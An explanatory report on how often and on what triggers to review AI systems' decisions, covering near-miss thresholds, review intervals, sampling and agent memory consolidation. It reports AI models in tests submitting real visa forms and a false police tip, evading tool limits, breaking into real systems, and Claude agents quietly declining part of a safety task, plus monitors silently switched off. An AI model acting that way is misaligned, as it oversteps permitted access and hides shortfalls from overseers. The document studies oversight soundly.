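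The insurer should sort near misses by what happened, at first at least, because staff can see that on the day but can't yet see the cause. If the insurer starts a review, the reviewer can then split the group by cause. A large group can hide a small change, as with overrides, so the insurer should keep separate counts for labels the log already records, such as the type of form.

Gomez and colleagues instead let incidents match on a technical, capability or contextual root cause, with different time windows for different kinds of match. This suits a specialist team with time to classify each incident, but it is probably too demanding for a claims handler.

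### Fewer events when the stakes are higher

A false alarm takes the same 12 hours whether the near misses involved $50 or $50,000. Missing a real fault is far worse in the second case, so the insurer should accept more false alarms there. For a category with an average of one near miss a month, it might choose these thresholds (the figures are invented):

| Worst plausible result for a customer | Near misses in a month that start a review | Expected false alarms |
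|---|---|---|
| Injury, or a loss of $5,000 or more | 1 | Not relevant, because every event gets a review |
| Loss of $1,000 to $5,000 | 3 | About one a year |
| Loss of $100 to $1,000 | 4 | About one in four and a half years |
| Loss under $100 | 5 | About one in 23 years |

The insurer can move an event up or down based on how many defences remained. If a clerk stops a $900 payment that two other checks would have caught, the insurer can leave the event in its row. If the clerk was the last check, the insurer could move it up one row.

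A single near miss at the top of the table should start a review without any statistical test, because waiting to find out whether it was a fluke means waiting for a second event that could kill someone.

### Driverless taxis and school buses

Waymo operates driverless taxis in several US cities. In Texas, as in most of the country, drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights to let children on or off. On 20 August 2025, Waymo released software that changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, that some cars stopped for a school bus, then determined that they were blocking it and drove on while its lights were still flashing (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025).

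The first known case happened on 22 September, a few days after most of the fleet received the software, and Waymo's field monitoring detected it. The first of 12 citations came from an event on 25 September. In October, Waymo's engineers investigated a rise in the rate of such events and found the cause. On 30 October, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next normal release, and by 17 November every affected car had it. Waymo filed a recall in December.

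Media reports prompted NHTSA to open an investigation on 17 October, according to its record, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the school buses recorded the cars, and the school district had documented 19 violations when it asked Waymo to stop driving while children travel to and from school. NHTSA then asked Waymo whether it would do so, whether it had a fix and whether it planned a recall.

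Only some of these events were near misses. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in one Austin case a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street, which is a near miss under any definition. A car that passes after the last child has sat down has broken the law without endangering anybody. Waymo pointed out that no car hit anyone and that the sensors for avoiding pedestrians were working throughout, so under aviation's test some of these events would be ordinary incidents, because another safeguard remained. But the same software produced the harmless cases and the frightening one, and the worst plausible result is a child's death, so the threshold for a review should be one event.

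With a threshold of one, the event of 22 September would have started a review. A version of the European rule without its harm requirement would have started one after the event of 25 September, if somebody had seen the two events as alike. Waymo's actual trigger, a rise in the rate, started one in October. The review dates therefore differ by only a few weeks, though most of the citations may date from those weeks. This comparison holds only if staff saw each event soon after it happened. Waymo's account doesn't give the date when staff first looked at the 22 September event, which they only later identified as the first of its kind.

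By late January 2026 Austin had documented 23 cases of the cars passing school buses, and a district spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that the cases had continued after the recall to fix the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account, describes one from 12 January. The car stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus was still loading children.

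The software fault that Waymo had fixed apparently played no part in that event, so anyone counting by root cause would have recorded it as the first of a new kind. The school district counted cars that passed its buses, so it could see that the problem had continued after the fix. This is a good reason to count events by what happened rather than by their cause.

Five other vehicles passed the same bus during the same stop. Waymo's safety board also considered how often human drivers pass stopped school buses before it decided on the recall. Comparing the cars with human drivers helps to judge how dangerous the cars are, but it is no reason to skip a review. Unlike a human driver's mistake, one car's mistake may be one that every car in the fleet would make.

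In November 2026 the regulator opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether the fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after 17 November 2025. This alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after the fix was much longer. Suppose there were 20 incidents in the nine weeks between the software's wide release and the end of the fix, and 25 in the roughly 35 school weeks that followed. Most would have come after the fix, even though the weekly rate had fallen from 2.2 to 0.7. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the public can't see the total count, so outsiders can't calculate the real rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

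Violations per vehicle would be a poor measure because the size of the fleet is uncertain. The regulator estimated it at 2,000 vehicles in October 2025, and Waymo's recall two months later covered 3,067. If violations rose by half over that period, the cause might only be more cars, but some of the fleet's apparent growth might come from a better estimate of its size. Fleet size also doesn't account for seasonal changes, since the cars meet hardly any school buses in July. It would be more useful to measure violations per stopped school bus encountered, which Waymo could probably calculate from its cars' recordings.

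A lower rate would be good news for Waymo's engineers, but it wouldn't determine whether to hold another review. With a threshold of one, the first car to pass a school bus after 17 November was enough to start one. The regulator has opened an inquiry but has not yet found that the fix was inadequate.

### Twenty visa applications

A counting rule is simpler to apply to the Anthropic model that filed real visa applications during tests. *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (EconoTimes, 2026) dates one application to May 2026 and 19 to August. *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* (Cross, 2026) reports that the model filed them after practice environments failed to load. If so, the applications have the same apparent cause.

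Any of the rules would have started a review. A threshold of one would have done so in May and might have prevented the other 19. "Twice within six months" would have done so at the first August filing. Even the rule of four in a month would have prevented most of them if a review had followed immediately.

But a near miss can't count toward a threshold until someone notices it. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic found the applications later, when reviewers read transcripts of the tests, and told US officials in early October. EconoTimes doesn't say when the reviewers found them. If they found all 20 together, the May application had gone unnoticed for at least two months and perhaps five. Anthropic needed a better threshold less than it needed a way to detect the first application, such as an automatic alert whenever a model under test submits a form to a live government website.

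Even if an official had opened one of the incomplete applications, they would probably have rejected it and lost some time, so for the public this was closer to a harmless incident than a near miss. But it was also a failure of control for Anthropic, and such a failure should start a review regardless of the harm.

Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, describes a related case that came much closer to harm. During a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a tip form on a police website and wrote about an unsolved murder, "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Detectives could have spent days on the tip or questioned somebody because of it.

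Whether the tip and the visa applications are "the same" depends on how incidents are grouped. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) puts sensitive forms submitted on real websites in one category, and has three others for exploiting a software flaw, getting around a restriction on data, and using link shorteners to evade a limit in a tool. A count of visa applications alone would have stayed at one until August. Including everything models under test did on live websites without permission would have made the count higher, and it might have risen earlier, since EconoTimes reports that the activity intensified in July.

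If one broken practice form led to all 19 applications in August, they are closer to one observation than to 19. This doesn't affect a threshold of one, but for a Poisson threshold the insurer should count repeated runs of the same failed task once and record the number of repeats separately.

Anthropic says the cases it has found had minimal real-world impact. According to Stan, the company has since switched off live internet access for its internal tests, which should prevent most events of this kind, whatever their causes.

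### Harm that never stops

Some harms are too common for any count of events to work as a trigger. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, about 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives that figure for possible signs of psychosis or mania, and a separate figure of 0.15% for explicit signs of suicidal planning. Such harm is continuous, so a review started by every case would never end, but the harm would never be reviewed if no single case were serious enough to start one.

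Grouping the cases doesn't fully solve this. When the authors tested the scale using its numerical descriptions, neither the mental-health case nor the sexualised images people made with Grok reached the fourth of five severity levels in any one category of harm. Both scored three in several categories, but the procedure had no way to add these scores up.

Gomez and colleagues propose raising an alarm when the rate, severity or distribution of a harm changes abnormally, rather than whenever the harm occurs. Banks already do this with fraud. They expect some losses every month and escalate when losses exceed a set tolerance. Gomez and colleagues propose that AI developers first agree on categories of harm, then measure them continuously, and only then set the alarm level. At present, OpenAI and Anthropic measure overlapping but different things and publish occasional snapshots. A developer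 that sets its own baseline can choose one that rarely triggers an alarm.

The principle is sound, but the Poisson method doesn't help choose the tolerance. With 500,000 cases a week, chance variation has a standard deviation of only about 700. A rise of 0.5% would be more than three standard deviations, so trivial changes, such as a school holiday, would trigger a review nearly every week. OpenAI would instead have to choose a rise large enough to matter. It might start a review at a 5% increase, which is 25,000 more people a week.

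The company should also compare each week's near-miss rate with a fixed starting point. If the rate rises by 2% a month and the company compares each month only with the one before, an alarm set for a 5% rise never goes off, even though the rate is 27% higher after a year. A cumulative-sum chart would catch this drift.

Like the chart of overrides, an alarm that responds only to change would never go off if the number stayed at 500,000 people a week, even if that was too many. A company therefore also needs an upper limit that isn't based on the usual level, or a fixed date to review whether that level is tolerable.

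The Grok images suit the proposal better. At the peak, users generated about 6,700 of them an hour. Someone watching the hourly rate could have seen the rise on the first day, but at that speed users could have generated millions of images before a monthly check. Some of the images showed minors, so one confirmed case was reason enough to act.

### Will people stop reporting?

Any threshold gives staff a reason not to report near misses. If the fourth near miss in a month leads to a 12-hour review, the handler who sees it may decide it wasn't really a near miss. A threshold of one is worse in this respect, because every report then makes work for the person who files it.

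Aviation deals with this by protecting people who report. Under ASRS, the confidential reporting scheme that NASA runs, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can normally avoid a fine or a suspended licence. NASA removes names before it analyses the reports. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

Pilots' steady use of ASRS suggests that they value this protection, but a before-and-after comparison from Denmark is more direct. A 2001 Danish law made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected those who filed them from punishment. Peter Majgaard Nørbjerg of Naviair, the Danish air traffic service, recorded 15 reports in the year before the new system and 980 in its first year. The new system probably covered a wider range of events, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but such a large increase is hard to explain without the protection.

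The Danish figures also show why a count of voluntary reports makes a poor trigger. The 65-fold rise in reports would have raised an alarm on every chart in this section, although flying over Denmark had not become 65 times as dangerous. ASRS likewise warns that its numbers can't show how often an event happens, because nobody knows what share of events people report.

The insurer should therefore apply its thresholds to events that a computer counts, such as payments that the software blocks, and read voluntary reports for their content. The count of blocked payments doesn't depend on whether staff report them. The school district's count from Austin's cameras likewise didn't depend on what Waymo or its passengers chose to report. If the insurer must count voluntary reports, it should start a new baseline whenever it changes the rules or makes the form easier to fill in.

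### Reviewing close calls in batches

The US veterans' health service has another way to handle events that are too frequent to investigate one by one. Its hospitals investigate each case of serious harm to a patient individually, but they can put common close calls, such as falls and medication errors that could have been serious, into an *aggregated review*. Staff record a few standard facts about each event when it happens. A team then examines the events together, originally once a quarter, and looks for shared causes.

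The insurer has two near misses a month, so a three-month batch contains six. Reviewing the six together might take 12 hours, compared with 72 for six full reviews. A reviewer who reads all six files together is also more likely to notice that three involve the same form. And because the review happens however many near misses there are, a handler who leaves out the fourth doesn't save anyone any work.

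The disadvantage of quarterly batches is that a fault that appears just after one can continue for three months before anyone discusses it, which is too long for a system that can repeat a mistake 19 times in a month. The insurer could keep the quarterly batch but bring it forward when a count crosses its threshold. Events that could cause serious harm would still get their own immediate review. At Anthropic, a batch at the end of June would have included the visa application from May, if it had been logged, a month before the first of the other 19.

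## How often to review when nothing has gone wrong

A quarterly review of a batch of past decisions takes place whether or not staff have noticed a problem. Consequential events, corrections and counts of near misses can start a review only after a person or a program has detected something. When a detector breaks, the alarms stop, and the month looks like one without problems.

### The setting that switched off the log

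Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, discloses a failure of this kind. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to block conversations that could help somebody build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) explains that from May 2025 to April 2026 these did not run on any traffic through the company's human-feedback platforms, where contractors talk to its models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so flagged traffic "was not recorded or propagated to any review mechanisms".

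Anthropic later had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, scan everything people had typed during those months. The scan flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations with possible harmful uses but no clearly concerning misuse.

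Someone could have noticed the gap without waiting for harm. Testers were using these platforms to provoke the conversations that the classifiers should flag, and the later scan found about 100 high-risk transcripts for each month of the gap, so eleven months without a single flag would have been very strange. But only someone who counted flags separately for these platforms, and had a rough idea how many to expect, would have noticed.

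Scheduling a review didn't help either. Anthropic published its first *Risk Report* in February 2026, while the filters were still off. In its August report, Anthropic admits that the earlier one "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". A periodic review should therefore start with a list of every place where the system runs, including those nobody thinks of as risky, and then test the detectors in each. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), an unsigned commentary, suggests regularly feeding monitors inputs known to break the rules. The home insurer could submit an invented claim with a wrong account number once a month and check that the payment software blocks it. The test takes a few minutes and exposes no customer's file.

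Anthropic was also slow to find other recent incidents. In tests of hacking ability, its models got into real systems. According to Anthropic, the earliest of these incidents dated from April 2026, and it began reviewing the transcripts on 23 July. The office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House, pointed out in a letter that this was two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, and that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests its own systems would have caught the incidents. A wider search went through 481 million transcripts but, as The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* notes, did not find an incident from January until August.

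By contrast, Anthropic took only three days to discover that Claude agents were quietly declining part of a safety research task, when someone read the agents' shared notebook, according to *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026). The blogger complains that mistakes like the logging gap "often stick around so long".

### What an interval costs

Reviewing more often costs more money, but reviewing less often leaves faults undetected for longer. As an invented example, suppose a thorough periodic review costs the insurer $20,000, a new hidden fault arises about once every two months, and each fault costs customers $10,000 a month until somebody finds it. Let c be the cost of a review, r the monthly rate of new faults, h the monthly harm from each fault, and T the number of months between reviews.

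The insurer spends c/T a month on reviews. A fault can arise at any point between two reviews, so on average it runs for half the interval, T/2, and does hT/2 of harm. With r new faults a month, the total cost per month is:

c/T + rhT/2

This cost is lowest when T = √(2c/(rh)). With the insurer's numbers, T is √8, or about 2.8 months. At that point the two parts of the cost are equal.

| Months between reviews | Monthly cost of reviews | Monthly harm before discovery | Total |
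|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $20,000 | $2,500 | $22,500 |
| 2 | $10,000 | $5,000 | $15,000 |
| 2.8 | $7,100 | $7,100 | $14,100 |
| 4 | $5,000 | $10,000 | $15,000 |
| 6 | $3,300 | $15,000 | $18,300 |
| 12 | $1,700 | $30,000 | $31,700 |

Factories have used the same mathematics since 1913, when the engineer Ford Harris worked out how many parts to order at a time. The total cost is not very sensitive to the interval. Any interval from two to four months keeps the cost within about 6% of the minimum, so the insurer can review quarterly because that suits the accounts department. Even if its estimate of r is four times too high or too low, the interval is off by only a factor of two, and the total cost is 25% above the minimum.

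The formula depends on four assumptions, any of which can be wrong: faults arise at a steady rate, each does constant harm, every review finds every fault, and nothing else finds any.

If handlers would catch half of the faults within a few days anyway, only the other half count towards r, and the best interval rises to four months. But the insurer has to be sure that the handlers are catching them. Anthropic would presumably have said that its classifiers were catching problems too.

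The harm from a fault may also grow, as it did with the routing bug that affected Claude in August 2025. If each fault starts out harmless and its monthly harm rises by $10,000 every month, the best interval between reviews falls to 2.3 months.

Missed faults matter more. If a review finds each fault with probability p, the average fault lasts T(1/p − ½) instead of T/2. If reviews catch only half of the faults, the insurer should hold one every 1.6 months, and its total cost rises to about $24,500 a month. It could pay up to three times as much for a review that catches every fault and still save money. A manager with a small budget should therefore be wary of making reviews less thorough in order to hold them more often.

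An insurer that has never looked for hidden faults can't estimate r reliably from its records. It has found none, so its estimate would be zero, which would imply that it never needs to look. It has to start with a guess, hold a few reviews, and revise the guess based on what it finds.

The value of h also depends on whose losses are counted. In the example, the harm falls on customers. If the insurer counted only the tenth of it that it bears through refunds and lost business, it would review every nine months instead of every three, which would be the correct interval for its own losses. A regulator can correct for this by setting a maximum interval. The formula doesn't work for deaths or other irreversible harm, because an average over many faults means little if one of them is a catastrophe. The term c also leaves out the loss of privacy each time a reviewer opens a customer's file.

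### Sampling by the clock and by the event

Control engineers face a precise version of the choice between reviewing on set dates and reviewing after events. A controller keeps a quantity such as temperature near a target, and can correct it either at regular times or whenever the error gets too big. In *Comparison of Periodic and Event Based Sampling for First-Order Stochastic Systems* (1999), Karl Johan Åström and Bo Bernhardsson compared the two methods for very simple systems.

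In the simplest model, the quantity wanders randomly away from its target, and each correction returns it to the target immediately. The expected squared error then grows in proportion to the time since the last correction. In units where it grows by one per unit of time, correcting the quantity every T units means the expected squared error rises from zero to T between corrections and averages T/2.

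An event-based controller makes a correction only when the error reaches a limit a in either direction. This takes a² units of time on average, and the average squared error is a²/6. The two controllers make equally many corrections when a² equals T. The event-based controller's average squared error is then T/6, a third of the periodic controller's.

This result is a weaker argument for event triggers than it seems, because the event-based controller saves only on corrections. Its sensor measures the error continuously and without mistakes, and the model treats this monitoring as free. For the insurer, checking takes the most effort, because someone must spend 20 minutes on a file to find out that a claim is in the wrong queue. The result applies quite well to payments above the system's limit, which software can count automatically. It doesn't apply to handwritten claims that wait an extra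 ten days, because nothing is set up to detect them. Software faults also tend to appear suddenly, whereas the error in the model drifts gradually.

If the sensor fails, the event-based controller never acts again, and its error grows without limit. Karl-Erik Årzén, another control engineer, also published a simple event-based controller in 1999, and his design addresses a related weakness. It acts when the error has changed enough or when a set maximum time has passed since it last acted. The insurer should do the same, with event triggers for whatever its detectors can pick up and a maximum gap between reviews for everything else.

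### How many decisions to read

A periodic review of a busy system has to rely on a sample. Suppose the reviewers read 300 claims drawn at random, which takes 100 hours, and find nothing wrong. If 1% of all claims were wrong, the chance of finding no errors in 300 would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. The reviewers can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%. A statistical shortcut called the *rule of three* puts the 95% upper limit on the error rate at about 3/n after n decisions with no fault.

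The same clean sample is weak evidence about rarer faults. If one claim in 1,000 is wrong, a sample of 300 has a 74% chance (0.999^300) of including no wrong claims. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, the reviewers would have to read about 3,000 claims from a very large pool, or about 1,900 of the 3,000 the insurer handles in a quarter. Reading those 1,900 would take more than 600 hours.

This assumes that reviewers recognise every wrong decision they read. If they spot only half of them, finding no errors in 300 claims puts the error rate below 2%, not 1%.

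The arithmetic also applies to the 30 red-teaming transcripts that Anthropic's staff read. Finding no clear misuse in 30 of the 378 transcripts is compatible with misuse in up to 9% of the full set, or about 34. The Next Web reports that Anthropic thinks a malicious person could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Such a person would have been hardest to tell from an honest tester in these transcripts. Reading all 378 would have been a modest addition to a scan of 133 million exchanges.

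People still need to review a sample of decisions even when software checks every decision. If the insurer had a second model check all 3,000 claims in a quarter, it would learn how much that model misses only by having people read some of the claims it passed.

One of two faster ways to find rare faults is to review a specific group of claims instead of sampling from all of them. Suppose one brand of invoice appears in one claim out of 200, and the system misreads a fifth of those. Across all claims that is a fault rate of one in 1,000, which a general sample of 300 would probably miss. But one quarter's claims include only about 15 invoices of that brand, and a reviewer who reads them all, in five hours, has a 96% chance of finding a misread one. The insurer can't do this for every feature, so it would start with groups that are new, unusual or costly to get wrong.

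Organizations that use the same AI system can also share the work of reviewing it. For example, if 200 insurers each read 15 randomly chosen claims and send the results to their common vendor, they will have read 3,000 in total. This would probably reveal a fault in the shared model, but it might miss one caused by a single insurer's settings.

Small samples can also be better than large ones if they are frequent. A fault that affects 1% of claims has a 39% chance of appearing in a sample of 50. If reading 50 claims costs $1,000, the formula for imperfect reviews gives an interval of about ten days and a total cost of roughly $6,400 a month, less than half the total for the $20,000 review. But the reader has to recognise a new fault from one wrong claim, when the system makes a few isolated mistakes every month anyway. Frequent small samples therefore suit faults that look odd straight away,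 while a slight rise in an ordinary kind of error calls for the larger sample. Reading 50 claims only once a quarter would leave a 1% fault undiscovered for about six months on average.

### Intervals that change

A fixed schedule treats a system with three clean years behind it the same as one that failed its last two reviews. Factories that inspect goods in batches solved this long ago. ISO 2859-1, an international standard for *acceptance sampling*, in which an inspector accepts or rejects a whole batch on the evidence of a sample, has rules for switching between three levels of inspection. In the 1999 edition, they work roughly like this:

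- Inspection starts at the normal level.
- If the inspector rejects two out of five or fewer consecutive batches, inspection tightens.
- Five accepted batches in a row bring it back to normal.
- If the number of batches rejected under tightened inspection reaches five, inspection stops until the supplier has improved its process.
- After a long enough run of good results, inspection may drop to a reduced level, provided that production is steady and the responsible authority agrees.
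- A single rejected batch, or irregular production, ends reduced inspection.

The reduced level is easier to lose than to earn, which is sensible because a smaller sample is less likely to reveal that things have got worse.

The insurer could treat each month's claims as a batch. It might read 50 a month normally, 150 after two bad months out of five, and 20 after a good year. The equivalent of stopping inspection would be switching off same-evening payment and having people approve every claim until somebody fixes the fault. A factory inspector can send a bad batch back, but the insurer has already paid or refused the claims, so it should be slower to reduce its checks. Five clean months at 20 claims a month are only 100 claims, so the error rate could still be almost 3%.

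The condition about steady production matters most for AI. A factory may run the same process for years, but a vendor can replace the insurer's model overnight, and the old version's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. The same is true when the insurer uses the system for a new task, such as sorting flood claims after two years of sorting burst-pipe claims. Either change should end any reduced level of review and trigger a separate review.

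Whether an extra review after each model update saves money depends on how narrow that review is. Suppose the vendor updates the model every two months, and four-fifths of hidden faults arrive with an update. If the insurer reviews each update after two weeks, the calendar review is needed only for the other faults, which arise at 0.1 a month, and its best interval rises from 2.8 months to 6.3. But if each update review costs the full $20,000, the total comes to about $18,300 a month, more than with the calendar review alone. If the insurer instead runs 300 old claims through both versions and reads only those that end up in different queues, the review might cost $5,000, and the total would fall to about $10,800 a month. The insurer needs to know about every update, so the contract should require the vendor to report each one.

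### Calendars already in force

Several rules already set review intervals for AI developers and users. Some of them require only a new risk assessment, which may or may not involve looking at the system's past decisions.

| Rule | Longest interval | After a change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's policy on catastrophic risk | A risk report every three to six months | A separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model |
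| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | An updated report at least every six months on a company's most capable models, with exceptions, and an assessment of its safety framework every 12 months | An update when the company has reason to think its case for safety no longer holds |
| California's privacy rules | A review of each risk assessment every three years | An update within 45 days of a material change |
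| New York City's law on hiring software | An independent bias audit no more than a year before use | None stated |

Under Anthropic's voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), risk reports are partly retrospective, because they must cover any noteworthy departures from the safeguards described in the previous report and whether decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable. The company also plans to commission a roughly yearly outside check of whether it followed its own procedures, which is an audit in the terms used here.

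The EU's code, published in July 2025, is also voluntary, although companies that sign it can use it to show they comply with the AI Act. A company can skip the six-monthly update if, for example, the model has not changed. That exception is sensible if faults come only from updates, but less so if users find new ways to misuse an old model.

California's three-year rule, set by the state's privacy agency, applies to businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions about people, such as hiring or lending, or that use personal data in other risky ways. New York City's law is the narrowest of the four but the closest to a review of past decisions. An independent auditor compares how often the software selects or highly scores people of different sexes, races and ethnicities.

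None of these four texts gives a reason for its interval. The closest thing to one is in the October 2024 entry of Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The company had finished a round of model evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months "to avoid lower-quality, rushed elicitation", meaning hurried attempts to find out what a model can do. This is a valid reason, and it fits the argument about missed faults, since a bad evaluation every three months can be worth less than a good one every six. But it concerns only the quality of the evaluation and leaves out how quickly the models were changing, which should affect the interval just as much.

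Anthropic published its two risk reports on 24 February and 14 August 2026, almost six months apart. The second covers events only up to 15 July, a delay that thezvi says would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long. In October, Anthropic said it was trying to publish more frequent standalone reports on its models' behaviour between the scheduled ones, which suggests that it also found the interval too long.

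The formula can also show how much harm would justify a given interval. If a review costs $20,000, six months is the best interval when the faults that arise in a typical month would together do about $1,100 of harm a month. The figure falls to about $280 for one year and $31 for three years. It's hard to believe that automated hiring or lending decisions at a large company carry so little risk. California's interval makes more sense as an outer limit for updating a document, and it would be a mistake for a business to use it as a schedule for reading decisions.

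A law that sets a review interval also doesn't guarantee that the reviews happen. In *Null Compliance* (2024), a study of New York City's law, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found bias audits from 18. Some of the others may not have used software that the law covers. Employers largely decide for themselves whether it applies, so outsiders can't tell how many were breaking the law.

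### Do reviews of ordinary work help?

Periodic reviews mostly turn up work that went well. The best evidence on whether people learn from reviewing such work comes from research on *debriefs*, also called after-action reviews, in which people go over a task they have just finished.

Scott Tannenbaum and Christopher Cerasoli combined 46 samples with 2,136 participants in *Do Team and Individual Debriefs Enhance Performance?* (2013). They found that debriefs improved performance by about 25% on average, an effect of 0.67 standard deviations. Nathanael Keiser and Winfred Arthur (2021) combined 61 studies, covering 915 teams and 3,499 individuals, and found a larger effect of 0.79. At that size, the average person who took part in a debrief does better than nearly four-fifths of those who did not. Both estimates may be somewhat high, because studies that find no effect are less likely to be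 published.

In *After-Event Reviews* (2005), Shmuel Ellis and Inbar Davidi followed Israeli soldiers through successive navigation exercises. After each day of training, one group discussed only its failures, while the other also discussed its successes. The soldiers who discussed both improved more. Before the experiment, soldiers in both groups had a richer understanding of what caused their failures than of what caused their successes, which suggests that people don't examine a success closely unless someone makes them. In a laboratory experiment that Ellis published with Rachel Mendel and Michal Nir in 2006, any kind of review helped after a failure, but after a success the most effective kind concentrated on what people had done wrong.

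The insurer's reviewers should therefore not skip the 48 claims out of 50 that the system sent to the right queue. They could check a few of them to see whether the system had a good reason for its choice or was right by accident. For example, a system that sends a forged invoice to the fraud investigators because the photograph is dark will also send them honest customers' invoices when the photographs are dark.

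All of these studies concern people and teams, who remember the discussion and try to do better next time. An AI model doesn't usually change because its operators held a meeting about it. The insurer's staff would still learn from a review and could then change the prompt, the checks or their own habits, but the figures of 25% and 0.79 don't measure how much a claims system would improve. The debriefs also usually took place soon after the task and included the people who had done it, unlike a quarterly review of ten-week-old claims by people who made none of the decisions. The overall effects in the two meta-analyses don't show whether such reviews work better monthly or yearly.

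## When an AI agent should review its own past decisions

A language model starts each session (one continuous stretch of work) with only its training and whatever text the software gives it, so it doesn't remember a debrief as a person would. To compensate, developers can have an AI agent write notes on its past work and read them before later tasks. The notes can change what the agent does, even though the underlying model stays the same.

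### From a log to a lesson

If the home insurer's system worked this way, one mistake might lead to a lesson as follows:

1. The software logs what the system read, which queue it chose and why.
2. A handler moves an honest burst-pipe claim out of the fraud queue, which triggers a reflection.
3. The software sends the log back to the model and asks what went wrong.
4. The model writes a lesson, such as "A dark photograph is not a sign of forgery, so ask for a better one", and the software stores it.
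5. Weeks later, another claim arrives with a dark photograph. The software finds the lesson and adds it to what the model reads.

The request in the third step can be strict. *Hierarchical Experimentalist Agents* (2026) includes one for an agent that has failed to get through a maze. The model must describe, in at most five sentences, the strategy it followed, the specific reason it failed and one concrete alternative. It must not invent parts of the map it never saw, and the lesson must make sense to an agent that no longer has the transcript of the failed attempt.

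The software also cuts any observation longer than 400 characters to its first and last 200. That probably does little harm in a maze, but if the insurer shortened invoices the same way, it might remove the account number that caused the mistake.

### Reflecting when enough has happened

*Generative Agents* (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated town whose characters each run on a language model. The model rates every event a character perceives from 1 to 10 for importance. The character reflects when the ratings of its latest events total more than 150, which happened two or three times a day. It picks questions that its recent experiences might answer, then writes conclusions and stores them with pointers to the records behind them. Later reflections can build on earlier ones.

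Suppose the insurer copied this rule and gave a routine claim 2 points, an override 6 and a stopped payment 10. An ordinary day with 32 routine claims and one override would add 70 points, so the total would be 140 after two days and pass 150 early on the third. On a stormy day with 100 claims, the system would reflect that afternoon even if it had handled every claim correctly. But a $90,000 payment that a clerk stopped just in time would add only 10 points, the same as five routine claims.

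The rule works for simulated characters, who need to make sense of their day whether or not anything went wrong. For the insurer, it would mostly measure how busy the system was. A cumulative-sum chart avoids this by subtracting the normal amount, and the insurer could do the same by subtracting 70 points a day. It would still need a separate rule that any stopped payment starts a reflection, whatever the point total.

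### Reflecting after a failure

Noah Shinn and colleagues used a simpler trigger in *Reflexion* (2023). After the agent attempts a task, it receives a score or a pass or fail. The model turns this feedback into a written lesson, which the agent reads before its next attempt. Over 12 rounds, this raised success on household tasks in a text-based game by 22 percentage points. It also improved results by 20% on questions that require several facts and by up to 11% on Python programming.

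Agents with this design usually keep few lessons. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a version in which a score of zero triggers a reflection. The memory holds at most three reflections, so a fourth replaces the oldest.

The insurer can't fully copy this because the agent in the experiments could try again, while a customer whose claim went to the wrong queue has already waited. The trigger also requires a report of the failure. An override provides one, but the system gets no report that handwritten claims are waiting an extra ten days.

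### Reflecting on a schedule

Several agent products now review their notes in the background, a process developers call *consolidation*. The model merges duplicates, replaces outdated entries and looks for patterns across sessions.

Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (May 2026) introduced a scheduled form of this called dreaming. Anthropic's documentation, *Dreams*, sets how many sessions each run can cover but leaves the interval to the developer. Outside developers had already found a similar feature, Auto Dream, in Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and *Deep Dive into Claude's Memory System* lists its settings. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, waits until a session has been idle for a while so that it doesn't summarise unfinished work. OpenAI's *Memories* doesn't give the waiting time, but *Codex CLI Memories* (2026), a post on a third-party site, does. *MIRIX-2.0* (2026)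 describes a research system that counts sessions instead.

| System | What starts a consolidation |
|---|---|
| Claude Managed Agents | The developer's schedule, with 1 to 100 sessions in each run |
| Auto Dream in Claude Code (switched off when found in March 2026) | At least 24 hours and five sessions since the last run |
| Codex | Six hours without activity in a session up to 30 days old, then a merge once enough notes have built up |
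| MIRIX-2.0 | Five task sessions waiting |

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes consolidation as predictable when scheduled, responsive when done during idle time, and precise but complex when triggered by an event. A schedule also catches notes that become wrong without an event to trigger a review. OpenAI's *Dreaming* gives the example of ChatGPT changing "You're going to Singapore in July" to "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

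These products use consolidation to make agents more helpful, and some of their settings would be wrong for a safety review. For example, Codex can skip a run when the user is close to a usage limit. If the insurer's system did that, it might put off its review in a storm month, when it had the most decisions to review.

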